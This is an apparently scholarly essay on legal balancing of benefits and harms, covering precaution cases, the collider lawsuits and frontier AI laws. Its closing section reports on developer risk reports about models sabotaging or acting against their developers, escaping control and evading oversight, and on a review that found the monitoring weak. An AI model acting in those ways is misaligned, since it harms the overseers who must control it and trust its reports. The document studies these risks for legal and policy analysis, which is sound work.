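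The top line describes the right that a measure limits, and the bottom line describes the competing interest that the measure serves. *I*₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and *I*₂ is how seriously the competing interest would suffer without the measure. *A* is the importance of each principle in the abstract, and the two values cancel out if they are equal. *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. The right prevails if *W* is above 1, and the competing interest prevails if *W* is below 1.

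Alexy grades *I* as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and *R* as reliable (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). His example is Germany's ban on cannabis, which the Federal Constitutional Court upheld. The ban certainly limited people's liberty, so *R*₁ was 1. The court considered the legislature's belief that the ban was needed to protect public health only plausible, so *R*₂ was ½. If the danger to health was serious and the loss of liberty moderate, the result is (2 × 1) / (4 × ½) = 1. This is a stalemate, so Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature. If the evidence had been weaker and graded ¼, the result would have been 2 and the ban would have failed.

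The formula discounts claims of large, diffuse benefits that have little support. A serious benefit that is only "not evidently false" scores 4 × ¼ = 1, the same as a light benefit that is certain. A judge could therefore give little weight to ROSS's argument about national security without denying that national security matters. But the formula has no separate term for the number of people affected, so it does not settle the argument in Bridges about whether small intrusions add up.

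Petersen objects that multiplication and division make sense only if the numbers measure real ratios, so that "serious" is truly twice "moderate". Alexy himself accepts that nobody can measure constitutional values that way. Petersen argues that if the numbers only rank, the choice of scale can decide the case. In the cannabis example, scoring "serious" as 3 instead of 4 changes the result to 2 / (3 × ½) = 1.33, and the ban fails even though the judgments about liberty and health are unchanged.

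Alexy answers that the numbers only illustrate a structure and that the result depends on judgments about seriousness. He prefers a scale that doubles because rights become harder to override as the interference grows. That supports a steep scale, but not that particular one. The formula is still useful as a checklist. For example, the Cologne judges would have had to state how reliable they thought the claim about European leadership in AI was.

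### The line and the rock

Critics of balancing make the more basic objection that judges cannot weigh unlike things. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bendix Autolite Corp. v. Midwesco Enterprises, Inc.* (1988), a case about an Ohio law that exposed out-of-state companies to lawsuits for longer than local ones, Justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". On this view, a judge who decides whether safer shopping outweighs shoppers' privacy is choosing between them, because the question has no correct answer.

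Three justices adopted the argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, and farm groups argued that the law's cost to out-of-state producers was excessive compared with its benefits. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the interests were incommensurable, adding, "Your guess is as good as ours." *Commerce in the Balance* (Jordan, 2024) notes that the other six justices apparently thought courts could weigh economic burdens against animal welfare. Dorf on Law's *Against Incommensurability in the Prop 12 Case and Beyond* (2023) describes Gorsuch's approach as something of a break with precedent.

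Defenders of balancing reply that two things can be comparable without sharing a common unit. Jordan distinguishes incommensurable goods, which no single scale measures, from incomparable goods, which are neither equal nor better or worse than each other. People often choose between incommensurable goods, such as a higher salary and a shorter commute. Petersen gives legislative examples, such as weighing privacy against crime prevention in a wiretapping law.

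Alexy adds that judges compare how much each thing matters under the constitution, not the things themselves. He cites a German ruling on cigarette health warnings, in which the court could call the result obvious because printing a warning is a light burden on a tobacco company and the danger of smoking is serious. This easy case shows that comparison is sometimes possible, but not that it is possible in a close case. *On Apples and Oranges*, a reply to Petersen, likewise distinguishes a moderate position on balancing from complete scepticism and complete optimism.

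Other scholars have tried to avoid needing a common unit by comparing proportions. In Petersen's version of the image, a judge asks whether a measure makes the line 20 percent longer and the rock only 10 percent lighter. Petersen sees two problems with this method. It assumes that the line and the rock matter equally, and it requires someone to say by what percentage a film ban reduces artistic freedom.

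A marginal comparison avoids part of the problem when a less harmful method produces the same benefit, because the judge then has to compare only the harms, which are alike. Petersen likens this to an economic change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This may be why so many of the AI cases depended on whether there was a less harmful alternative. The Third Circuit did not have to decide how many lost Westlaw sales better access to the law would justify, because ROSS could have built its search engine without the headnotes. The problem returns when the alternative provides less benefit, as it would for a chatbot whose safeguards drive away some lonely users.

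In *Total Freedom*, the Greek constitutional scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis objects on moral grounds that proportionality turns a clash of values into a question of "intensity or degree", as if a common unit could measure both sides. Judges then ask only how intense the treatment was, not whether it was right or wrong. Bridges might have said that police had no business scanning an innocent man, but the court noted that the scan was brief and the data was deleted.

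Alexy replies that balancing can protect people firmly. When a German satirical magazine called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer", the Federal Constitutional Court treated the remark as part of a running joke and held that damages would restrict free speech too much. When the magazine called him a "cripple", the court found a serious attack on his personality and let damages stand. Alexy considers such a humiliation almost impossible to justify. But this protection depends on rating the injury as very serious, and Tsakyrakis's complaint is strongest for slight injuries that may still be wrongs.

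Even if judges can weigh benefits against harms, they must decide which ones to count. Jordan points out that higher pork prices would lead shoppers to buy more chicken and beef, which would benefit other farmers. It would be arbitrary for a court to ignore such effects, but unmanageable to trace them all. OpenAI asks Stein to count medical research, and his critics could as easily ask him to count the harm to Wikipedia. The rule in Google v. Oracle, which considers benefits connected with new expression, is one way to draw a line, though no court has said exactly where that line falls.

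### Whether legislatures should decide

Gorsuch concluded that in a democracy such choices usually belong to the people and their representatives. He also argued that nothing in the Constitution's text or history authorised judges to strike down a state law on their own view of its costs and benefits, and that Congress was better equipped to compare them. Jordan reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thinks the Court should not take a side in philosophical disputes about whether values are comparable. He also objects that balancing stops a state from acting on moral views that do not add up gains and losses, including the view that its citizens should not be complicit in cruelty.

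This argument is weaker for most AI cases, because legislatures have already told judges and regulators to weigh benefits against harms. Congress wrote the four factors into section 107 and the comparison of injury with benefits into section 45(n), and EU legislators wrote a balancing test into Article 6(1)(f). A judge who refused to weigh would be overriding the legislature. In the pork case, by contrast, the farm groups wanted judges to overturn a law that voters had adopted.

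The argument does have force when a judge uses a broad benefit to change what a statute covers. The Cologne court narrowed the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data partly because a literal reading would have made generative AI impossible to train. That was a choice about AI policy, and the European Commission has since proposed adding an exception to the GDPR. Licensing is also a policy choice. Judge Stein can decide whether OpenAI owes the publishers money, but only Congress could create a collective licensing system that charges small developers less.

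Petersen notes that legislatures tend to neglect minorities and can be dominated by organised lobbies, so courts need some way to protect interests that politics represents badly. In AI disputes, poorly represented interests can be on either side. The shoppers whose faces Kmart scanned had no lobby, and neither do the people whom better driver assistance would save in ten years. Carmakers and AI developers can speak for future beneficiaries when it suits them, as they did in the Tesla appeal and the OpenAI case.

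Gorsuch's argument would change product liability the most. Judges created much of that law, and the jurors in the Tesla case weighed benefits against harm without having to explain their reasoning. A legislature could replace their judgment with a fixed safety standard, so makers would know in advance what they had to do. But it would have to choose that standard before anyone knew how the product would fail, whereas the Tesla jurors had the record of one driver's 23 strikeouts.

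## How courts have handled small chances of disaster

A judge asked to prevent a disaster has no record like the one the Tesla jurors studied. The harm lies in the future and will probably never happen, and nobody can name the victims, while the defendant can often count the jobs, sales or discoveries it would lose. Judges have faced this problem in cases about pollution, workplace chemicals, nuclear waste, antibiotics and particle physics.

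### Acting before proof

In the early 1970s, the Reserve Mining Company dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior from its iron ore plant in Silver Bay, Minnesota. At first, people thought the waste was no more harmful than sand. Scientists and lawyers later argued that it contained a mineral found in asbestos, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*. Duluth took its drinking water from the lake. The federal government sued in 1972 on behalf of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in April 1974 a trial judge ordered the company to stop dumping immediately.

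The following March the regional appeals court, the Eighth Circuit (1975), took a middle course. Doctors knew that breathing asbestos dust at work could cause cancer, but not whether swallowing the fibres could. The judges could not say that harm was more likely than not, but they held that the discharges posed a "potential threat" grave enough to require a remedy. The federal water law covered pollution "endangering" people's health, which can include pollution that has not yet made anyone ill.

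The uncertainty affected the judges' choice of remedy. The plant produced 12 percent of the country's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*, and the judges thought that a danger neither "imminent" nor "certain" did not justify closing it immediately. They gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its waste to a site on land, which it did in 1980, so the country kept the iron without the dumping in the lake.

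A year later the federal appeals court in Washington interpreted similar wording in a dispute about leaded gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in stages, and manufacturers argued that it had not proved exhaust fumes caused any harm. A panel ruled for the manufacturers, but the full court threw out that ruling and upheld the EPA in March 1976, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

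Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* that agencies "unequipped with crystal balls and unable to read the future" must work with conflicting evidence, and sometimes with almost none. He explained that danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a small one. Learned Hand had multiplied the same two quantities to define negligence. Wright's reasoning helps people who fear a rare disaster, but the EPA still needed evidence, and it had studies of lead in city air, dust and people's blood.

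The judges split five to four. *Precautionary Controls*, a commentary from the time, took the close vote as a sign that judges found predictions hard to review. The majority also deferred to the EPA's reading of "will endanger". Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, American judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, so an agency today would need to persuade them that Congress allowed it to act on a risk.

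Later evidence supported the EPA. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less of it. But studies in Duluth found no clear rise in cancer from the water. Authorities that act before they have proof will sometimes guard against dangers that turn out to be slight, and they cannot know beforehand which ones.

### Benzene and "significant risk"

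In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. OSHA had little evidence about low doses, but its policy was to assume that no dose of a cancer-causing chemical was safe unless industry proved otherwise.

According to *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*, Justice John Paul Stevens said at the hearing on OSHA's benzene rule, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." In July 1980, he wrote the leading opinion against the rule. The U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA could not make industry prove a safe level. In Stevens's view, the agency had to show that long-term exposure to benzene at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk. OSHA had to show only that a significant chance of death probably existed,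 not that any worker would probably die.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing gasoline vapour killed one person in a thousand. Both examples give the risk to one person, and the first gives it for a single drink. Counting the people exposed changes which risk ranks higher. The table assumes that 230 million Americans, roughly the population in 1980, each drink four glasses of water a day.

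| Risk | Chance of death | People at risk | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinated water | 1 in a billion per glass | 230 million | About 336 a year |
| Gasoline vapour | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 workers | 1 in total |
| A disaster that kills everyone | 1 in a million a year | 8 billion | 8,000 a year |

The average for the disaster is misleading in one way, since in almost every year nobody would die. But a regulator who looked only at the risk to each person would treat a one-in-a-million chance of losing everyone like a one-in-a-million chance of losing one worker. Stevens left some room for a different approach by saying that the agency should decide in the first instance what counts as a significant risk.

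OSHA returned in 1987 with an estimate that a working lifetime of exposure to benzene at 10 parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, against 10 at 1 part per million, and the lower limit took effect. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that the delay in lowering the limit would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths. OSHA could make its estimate because researchers had followed workers who breathed benzene, but nobody could compile such records for a disaster that has never occurred.

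### Nuclear waste and deference

An agency may also decide that a risk is small enough to accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, used a standard table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel. The original table had no figure for the long-term effects of storing the most dangerous waste because, the U.S. Supreme Court explained, the commission's staff believed engineers would develop a way to isolate it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged what the parties called the "zero release" assumption and won in the appeals court.

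The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and had overstated other effects in the table, which could offset an error about storage. She added that judges should generally defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

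Ethyl and Baltimore Gas let an agency treat an uncertain danger as serious or as negligible, provided that it explains its reasoning. *Environmental Decisionmaking* objects to such special deference because deciding how much proof to require involves both technical judgments and ethical choices that are hard to separate. For example, how sure officials should be that a waste site will never leak depends partly on what the present generation owes later ones, and engineers have no special authority on that question. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent reactor fuel, so nobody has tested the assumption that one would never leak.

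### Precaution in the EU

EU law recognises the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a risk before scientists have settled whether it is real. In December 1998 the Council of the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, including virginiamycin. It feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people and make related medicines ineffective. Pfizer, the only maker of virginiamycin, sued.

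Pfizer first asked the court to suspend the ban until it ruled on the case. The president of the EU's Court of First Instance refused in 1999, because the danger could not be ruled out and the consequences for public health would be very serious, according to a press release from the European Court of Justice. The president therefore gave more weight to the possible harm to the public than to Pfizer's certain loss of sales.

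In September 2002 the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims (UNEP, 2002). According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case, the judges held that authorities do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but may not act on a purely hypothetical one, "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The Council had some laboratory and field evidence that resistance could pass between bacteria. Its scientific advisers had thought this evidence too weak to justify a ban, but the court allowed the Council to disagree with them because it gave scientific reasons.

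The judges also treated cost-benefit analysis as part of proportionality. Farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, though at a higher cost, so the ban made meat more expensive but not unavailable.

### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes subatomic particles together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before the European laboratory CERN switched it on, a few people feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a lump of matter that would convert everything around it into more of the same. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider. They relied on a law that requires an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action".

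Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, in September 2008. She ruled that U.S. involvement was not a major federal action because the United States had paid about 9 percent of the construction cost ($531 million of $5.84 billion) and had no vote in CERN's council. The plaintiffs also cited the European precautionary principle, which has no force in American law. Gillmor acknowledged a real scientific disagreement but said that such policy disputes belonged in politics.

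The appeal failed on standing, the rule that a plaintiff must show a past or threatened injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) found that Wagner faced no "credible threat of harm" and had only a speculative fear. It added that the lack of an impact statement would not cause the destruction of the Earth, and that a court order would change nothing because Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

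The government had also argued, according to Ashley Tan, that the injury was not personal to the plaintiffs because the disaster could reach them only by destroying the whole world. The Ninth Circuit did not adopt this argument, which would prevent anyone from suing over the worst harms. In 2007 the Supreme Court had let Massachusetts sue over climate change, although everyone shares that harm too.

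European plaintiffs also failed. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that a Swiss court dismissed a suit because treaties protect CERN from legal action there, and that the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons. In Germany, a woman tried to make her government use its membership of CERN against the experiment. Germany's constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) rejected her complaint as insufficiently substantiated. It held that, however large the feared harm, she still had to describe at least a conceivable way it could happen, and that general distrust of physics was not enough.

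One German court did rule on the science, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. It relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports and found that a danger was impossible given scientific knowledge at the time.

No court weighed the collider's benefits. A marginal comparison would have helped little, because the collisions physicists wanted were the same ones the plaintiffs feared. A judge would have had to compare the whole experiment with no experiment.

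### Whether the experts could be wrong

Eric Johnson, then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, asked how a judge could have decided the collider case on its merits. He thought the usual tools would fail. American judges screen expert evidence partly by asking whether anyone has tested a theory and whether the field accepts it. The only full test was to run the collider, the very thing feared to be dangerous, and nearly everyone in the field wanted it to run.

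Cost-benefit analysis failed too. In 2004 Judge Richard Posner tried it on an earlier collider on Long Island, using guesses for the main figures. Johnson later changed two of those guesses slightly.

| Over ten years | Posner | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the research | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of the collider | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Chance of extinction | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
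| Loss from extinction | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Chance multiplied by loss | $500 million | $180 million |
| Net result | –$100 million | +$1.1 billion |

Johnson got the lower loss by valuing a life at $35,000 instead of $50,000. Either figure is far below the roughly $5 million that economists infer from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. The result depends just as much on the chance of disaster. With Posner's other figures, the collider's benefits equal its costs if that chance is 1 in 1.25 million, and nobody could say whether the true chance was higher or lower.

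Johnson proposed that the judge ask how likely the physicists were to be mistaken, rather than try to check the physics. He listed four sources of error and looked for signs of each.

| Source of error | What Johnson found |
|---|---|
| New or unstable theory | Physicists had twice dropped an argument for safety after new theoretical work |
| Mistakes in the work | Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, found that two safety papers on the Long Island collider had misread their own numbers |
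| Group habits | The field was close-knit, and a senior CERN physicist had described critics as "nuts" |
| Self-interest | Every author of the two main papers on black holes had ties to CERN |

One of the papers that Kent criticised described a chance of up to 1 in 5,000 of destroying the planet as leaving a comfortable margin. Few people outside physics would accept that risk for an experiment.

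The argument also has a mathematical form, which Johnson took from the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the experts' argument is sound, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose experts put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, their argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 if it is flawed. The total chance of disaster is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that their argument is flawed.

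The weak point in this argument is the one-in-10,000 figure. A flaw in a safety paper does not make the machine dangerous, since people often defend true conclusions with bad arguments. Nobody knows how dangerous the collider would be if the paper were wrong, so a plaintiff could choose a figure high enough to block almost any project. The German constitutional court rejected general distrust of science partly for this reason. Johnson also saw the problem, and wanted judges to rely on specific signs, such as how new a theory was and how fast physicists were revising it. He took no position on whether the collider should run.

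Johnson's evidence about self-interest is the strongest part of the case, because a judge can check it without knowing any physics and can order a remedy short of a ban. Francesco Calogero, a physicist whom Johnson cites, suggested appointing one team to assess the danger objectively and another to argue that it was real. Ordering such a review would have delayed the experiment without stopping it.

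### Likely harm and impending injury

A private plaintiff would have to get past two rules before a judge could consider evidence like Johnson's. Courts were sometimes more generous to plaintiffs in older cases. In 1946 a federal appeals court heard a case about a Kentucky coal company whose mining might cause a landslide onto a railway. The trial judge had thought a slide very unlikely to hit a passing train, but the appeals court ruled for the railway, writing that "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

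Under *Winter*, the naval sonar case, a judge can grant a preliminary injunction only if irreparable harm is likely. The Supreme Court held that the Ninth Circuit's standard, which required only a possibility of harm, was too lenient. The Navy had said that 40 years of sonar training off southern California had produced no documented injury to a marine mammal. Some courts, including the Ninth Circuit, still grant injunctions when a plaintiff raises serious questions and would suffer far more than the defendant, the test that Johnson thought most promising. But since *Winter* these plaintiffs must also show that irreparable harm is likely, so a one-in-a-million chance is not enough, however severe the harm.

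*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) concerned standing, the right to bring a lawsuit. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls to foreign contacts under a surveillance law. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The injury they feared depended on five events, from the government choosing to target their contacts to its recording their conversations. If each event had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. Most accounts of a technological catastrophe involve at least as many steps. The Court noted that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough, and repeated that alternative in 2014. It has not said whether a very small chance becomes substantial when the harm is enormous, as Wright held for regulators in Ethyl.

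Some groups have argued that a small risk to each of their members makes harm to at least one of them nearly certain. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. Each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule was about 1 in 200,000, but the group had some 490,000 members, so two or three of them would probably develop the disease. The Supreme Court rejected a similar statistical argument in *Summers* (2009), a case about forest management. Mank's paper *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2010) examines whether the 2006 ruling survives that decision. Mank had argued earlier that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test.

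Even if this method survives, it cannot help with a catastrophe. If each of 490,000 members has an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of cancer, the chance that at least one falls ill is about 91 percent. If a single event would kill them all, adding members does not raise the chance that at least one dies above 1 in 200,000.

### Agencies and private plaintiffs

Public authorities that wanted to act on uncertain evidence won in *Reserve Mining*, *Ethyl* and *Pfizer*. OSHA lost over benzene because it had not first estimated the risk, and won once it had. Private plaintiffs lost *Clapper*, *Winter* and every suit against the collider.

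This is partly because the agencies had better evidence. Lead, asbestos and benzene had already poisoned people at high doses, and the dispute was about low ones, whereas nobody had ever seen a strangelet. But the law treats agencies and private plaintiffs differently even when the evidence is equal. An agency can make a rule without having been injured itself, its statute may require it to act on a danger before harm is proven, and judges defer to its predictions. A private plaintiff has to show a personal injury that is nearly certain, and then persuade a judge who has no scientific staff.

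The difference is not absolute. The Kentucky railway won because it was easy to see how a mountainside might fall on a train, and because the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip. In 1985 the activist group Foundation on Economic Trends won an order delaying the first outdoor release of genetically engineered bacteria until the government had properly studied the risks. Judge Wright, who had written the majority opinion in Ethyl, also wrote the opinion in that case.

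Such victories usually lead to more study rather than a ban. Tri-Valley CAREs, a Californian citizens' group, opposed a laboratory for dangerous germs because terrorists might attack it or steal from it. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit required the Department of Energy to consider the possibility of an attack. The department did so and still found no significant impact, and the court accepted that finding, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012).

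Private plaintiffs therefore depend heavily on what agencies decide, and an agency can act on a small chance of disaster only if a legislature has given it the power. The EPA could restrict lead because Congress had written "will endanger" into the Clean Air Act six years before the ruling, but no regulator had comparable authority over the collider.

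## What frontier AI laws would ask a court to weigh

Legislators have begun to write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whereas no regulator had power over the Large Hadron Collider. By early December 2026 the EU and California had such rules in force, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was weeks from taking effect. Congress had passed no such law, and its most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, was in committee. The table also includes SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

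| Rule | Status | Disasters covered | Who enforces it | Do benefits count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In force | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | European Commission | Not in the duties themselves |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | State attorney general | No |
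| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Close to California's | State attorney general and financial regulator | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Close to California's | Secretary of Commerce, federal and state attorneys general | In audits, but not in emergency orders |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | State attorney general | Probably, through the word "unreasonable" |

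### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. According to Third Way's *What are frontier AI models*, the Act's threshold is 10²⁵ computing operations in training, but the Commission can designate models below it.

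Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail to these duties and singles out four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Signatories agree to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, with a safety margin, and to go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

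The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. People injured by a model cannot claim damages under the Act, but they may be able to under the new Product Liability Directive.

The Act does mention benefits in Article 7(2), which gives eleven factors the Commission must consider when it decides whether to add to the list of high-risk uses, which includes screening job applicants. Most of the factors concern harm, such as how many people a system could affect and whether they could reverse its decisions, but one is the size and likelihood of the benefit to individuals, groups or society at large. The Commission has no similar instruction to consider benefits when it decides whether a powerful model is too dangerous. A developer who challenged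 a restriction in the EU courts would have to raise the benefits through the general principle of proportionality.

### California and New York

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of at least the size shown in the table. The disaster must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaping its developer's control. The definition sets no minimum probability for the disaster.

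A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* reports that only the attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. It also reports that a company may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

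A court applying SB 53 would ask whether the company published its framework, followed it and told the truth, not whether the model's benefits justified its risks. The court could consider benefits only if the company had cited them in its framework as a reason for accepting some level of danger, and the dispute was about whether it had followed that part of the framework.

New York has largely copied this approach. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators rewrote it, and she signed the new version in March 2026. It cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according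 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The findings in the New York State Senate text still state an intention that developers take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the law's duties do not include this.

New York's attorney general could also use the state's general consumer law. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8811*, that law's test for unfair practices now follows the FTC's, which takes benefits into account. The attorney general could therefore face a defence based on benefits in a consumer case but not in a RAISE case about the same model.

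The two states nearly adopted a different rule. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, and let the attorney general seek an injunction. The first version of the RAISE Act contained a similar ban. "Unreasonable" comes from negligence law, where judges often consider how useful the risky conduct was, so a court applying either law would probably have had to weigh a model's benefits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it might hold back innovation that serves the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the state bills that followed as focusing more on transparency and less on liability.

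### Proposals in Congress

A June 2026 White House executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An executive order cannot override state statutes, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress replaces it.

The FRONTIER Act would replace some state requirements for AI developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing their own requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the bill's targets. States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, which would include most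 product liability and negligence law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, contains the clearest instruction on benefits of any of these texts. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether each company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The risk would be acceptable if the model's "anticipated benefits" outweighed it, given the probability and size of each.

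The definition compares a model's total benefits with its total harm. Suppose that a model's benefits are worth 1,000 lives, its expected toll is 100 lives, and a cheap safeguard would cut that toll to 10. The model meets the definition without the safeguard. An auditor could still recommend the safeguard, but the legal benchmark gives the company no reason to accept the recommendation. A jury applying the risk-utility test, by contrast, would compare the model with and without the safeguard. The word "anticipated" also allows benefits that nobody has yet seen to count.

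The bill's emergency powers would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" without considering its benefits. The Secretary could do so even if the model had passed its audit because its benefits outweighed its risks. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

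Other proposals give less detail. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that senators were negotiating a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, a federal power to block releases, and a ban on state AI laws. The senators had not yet published any text. If "duty of care" meant reasonable care, courts would probably weigh benefits as they do in negligence cases. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a House plan for emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The plan would let states adopt stronger rules.

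### Risk reports and outside reviews as evidence

A judge in a frontier-risk case would have no crash statistics. Much of the evidence would be documents in which a company argues that its own model is safe enough. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, a safety case.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). It covers models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes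 settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Outsiders have checked some of these arguments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim.

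In October 2026 METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, which concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

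Both sides in a lawsuit could quote this review. Anthropic could say that independent experts who had seen confidential material agreed with it. A regulator would answer that they agreed because the models had limited capability in July, which may not be true of a stronger model released the next year. The regulator has the stronger argument if the case is about a new model. If it is about harm from the July models, the conclusion matters more than the doubts about how Anthropic reached it.

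American evidence law would also treat the documents differently depending on who offers them. A plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it, but a company that offers its own report as proof that its model is safe faces the rule against hearsay. It would normally need to have its researchers testify and take questions from the other side, and METR's staff would probably have to testify too. In discovery, a plaintiff could demand the unpublished passages, which seem to have mattered in this case. A judge reviewing an agency's order usually reads the agency's file instead, without these restrictions.

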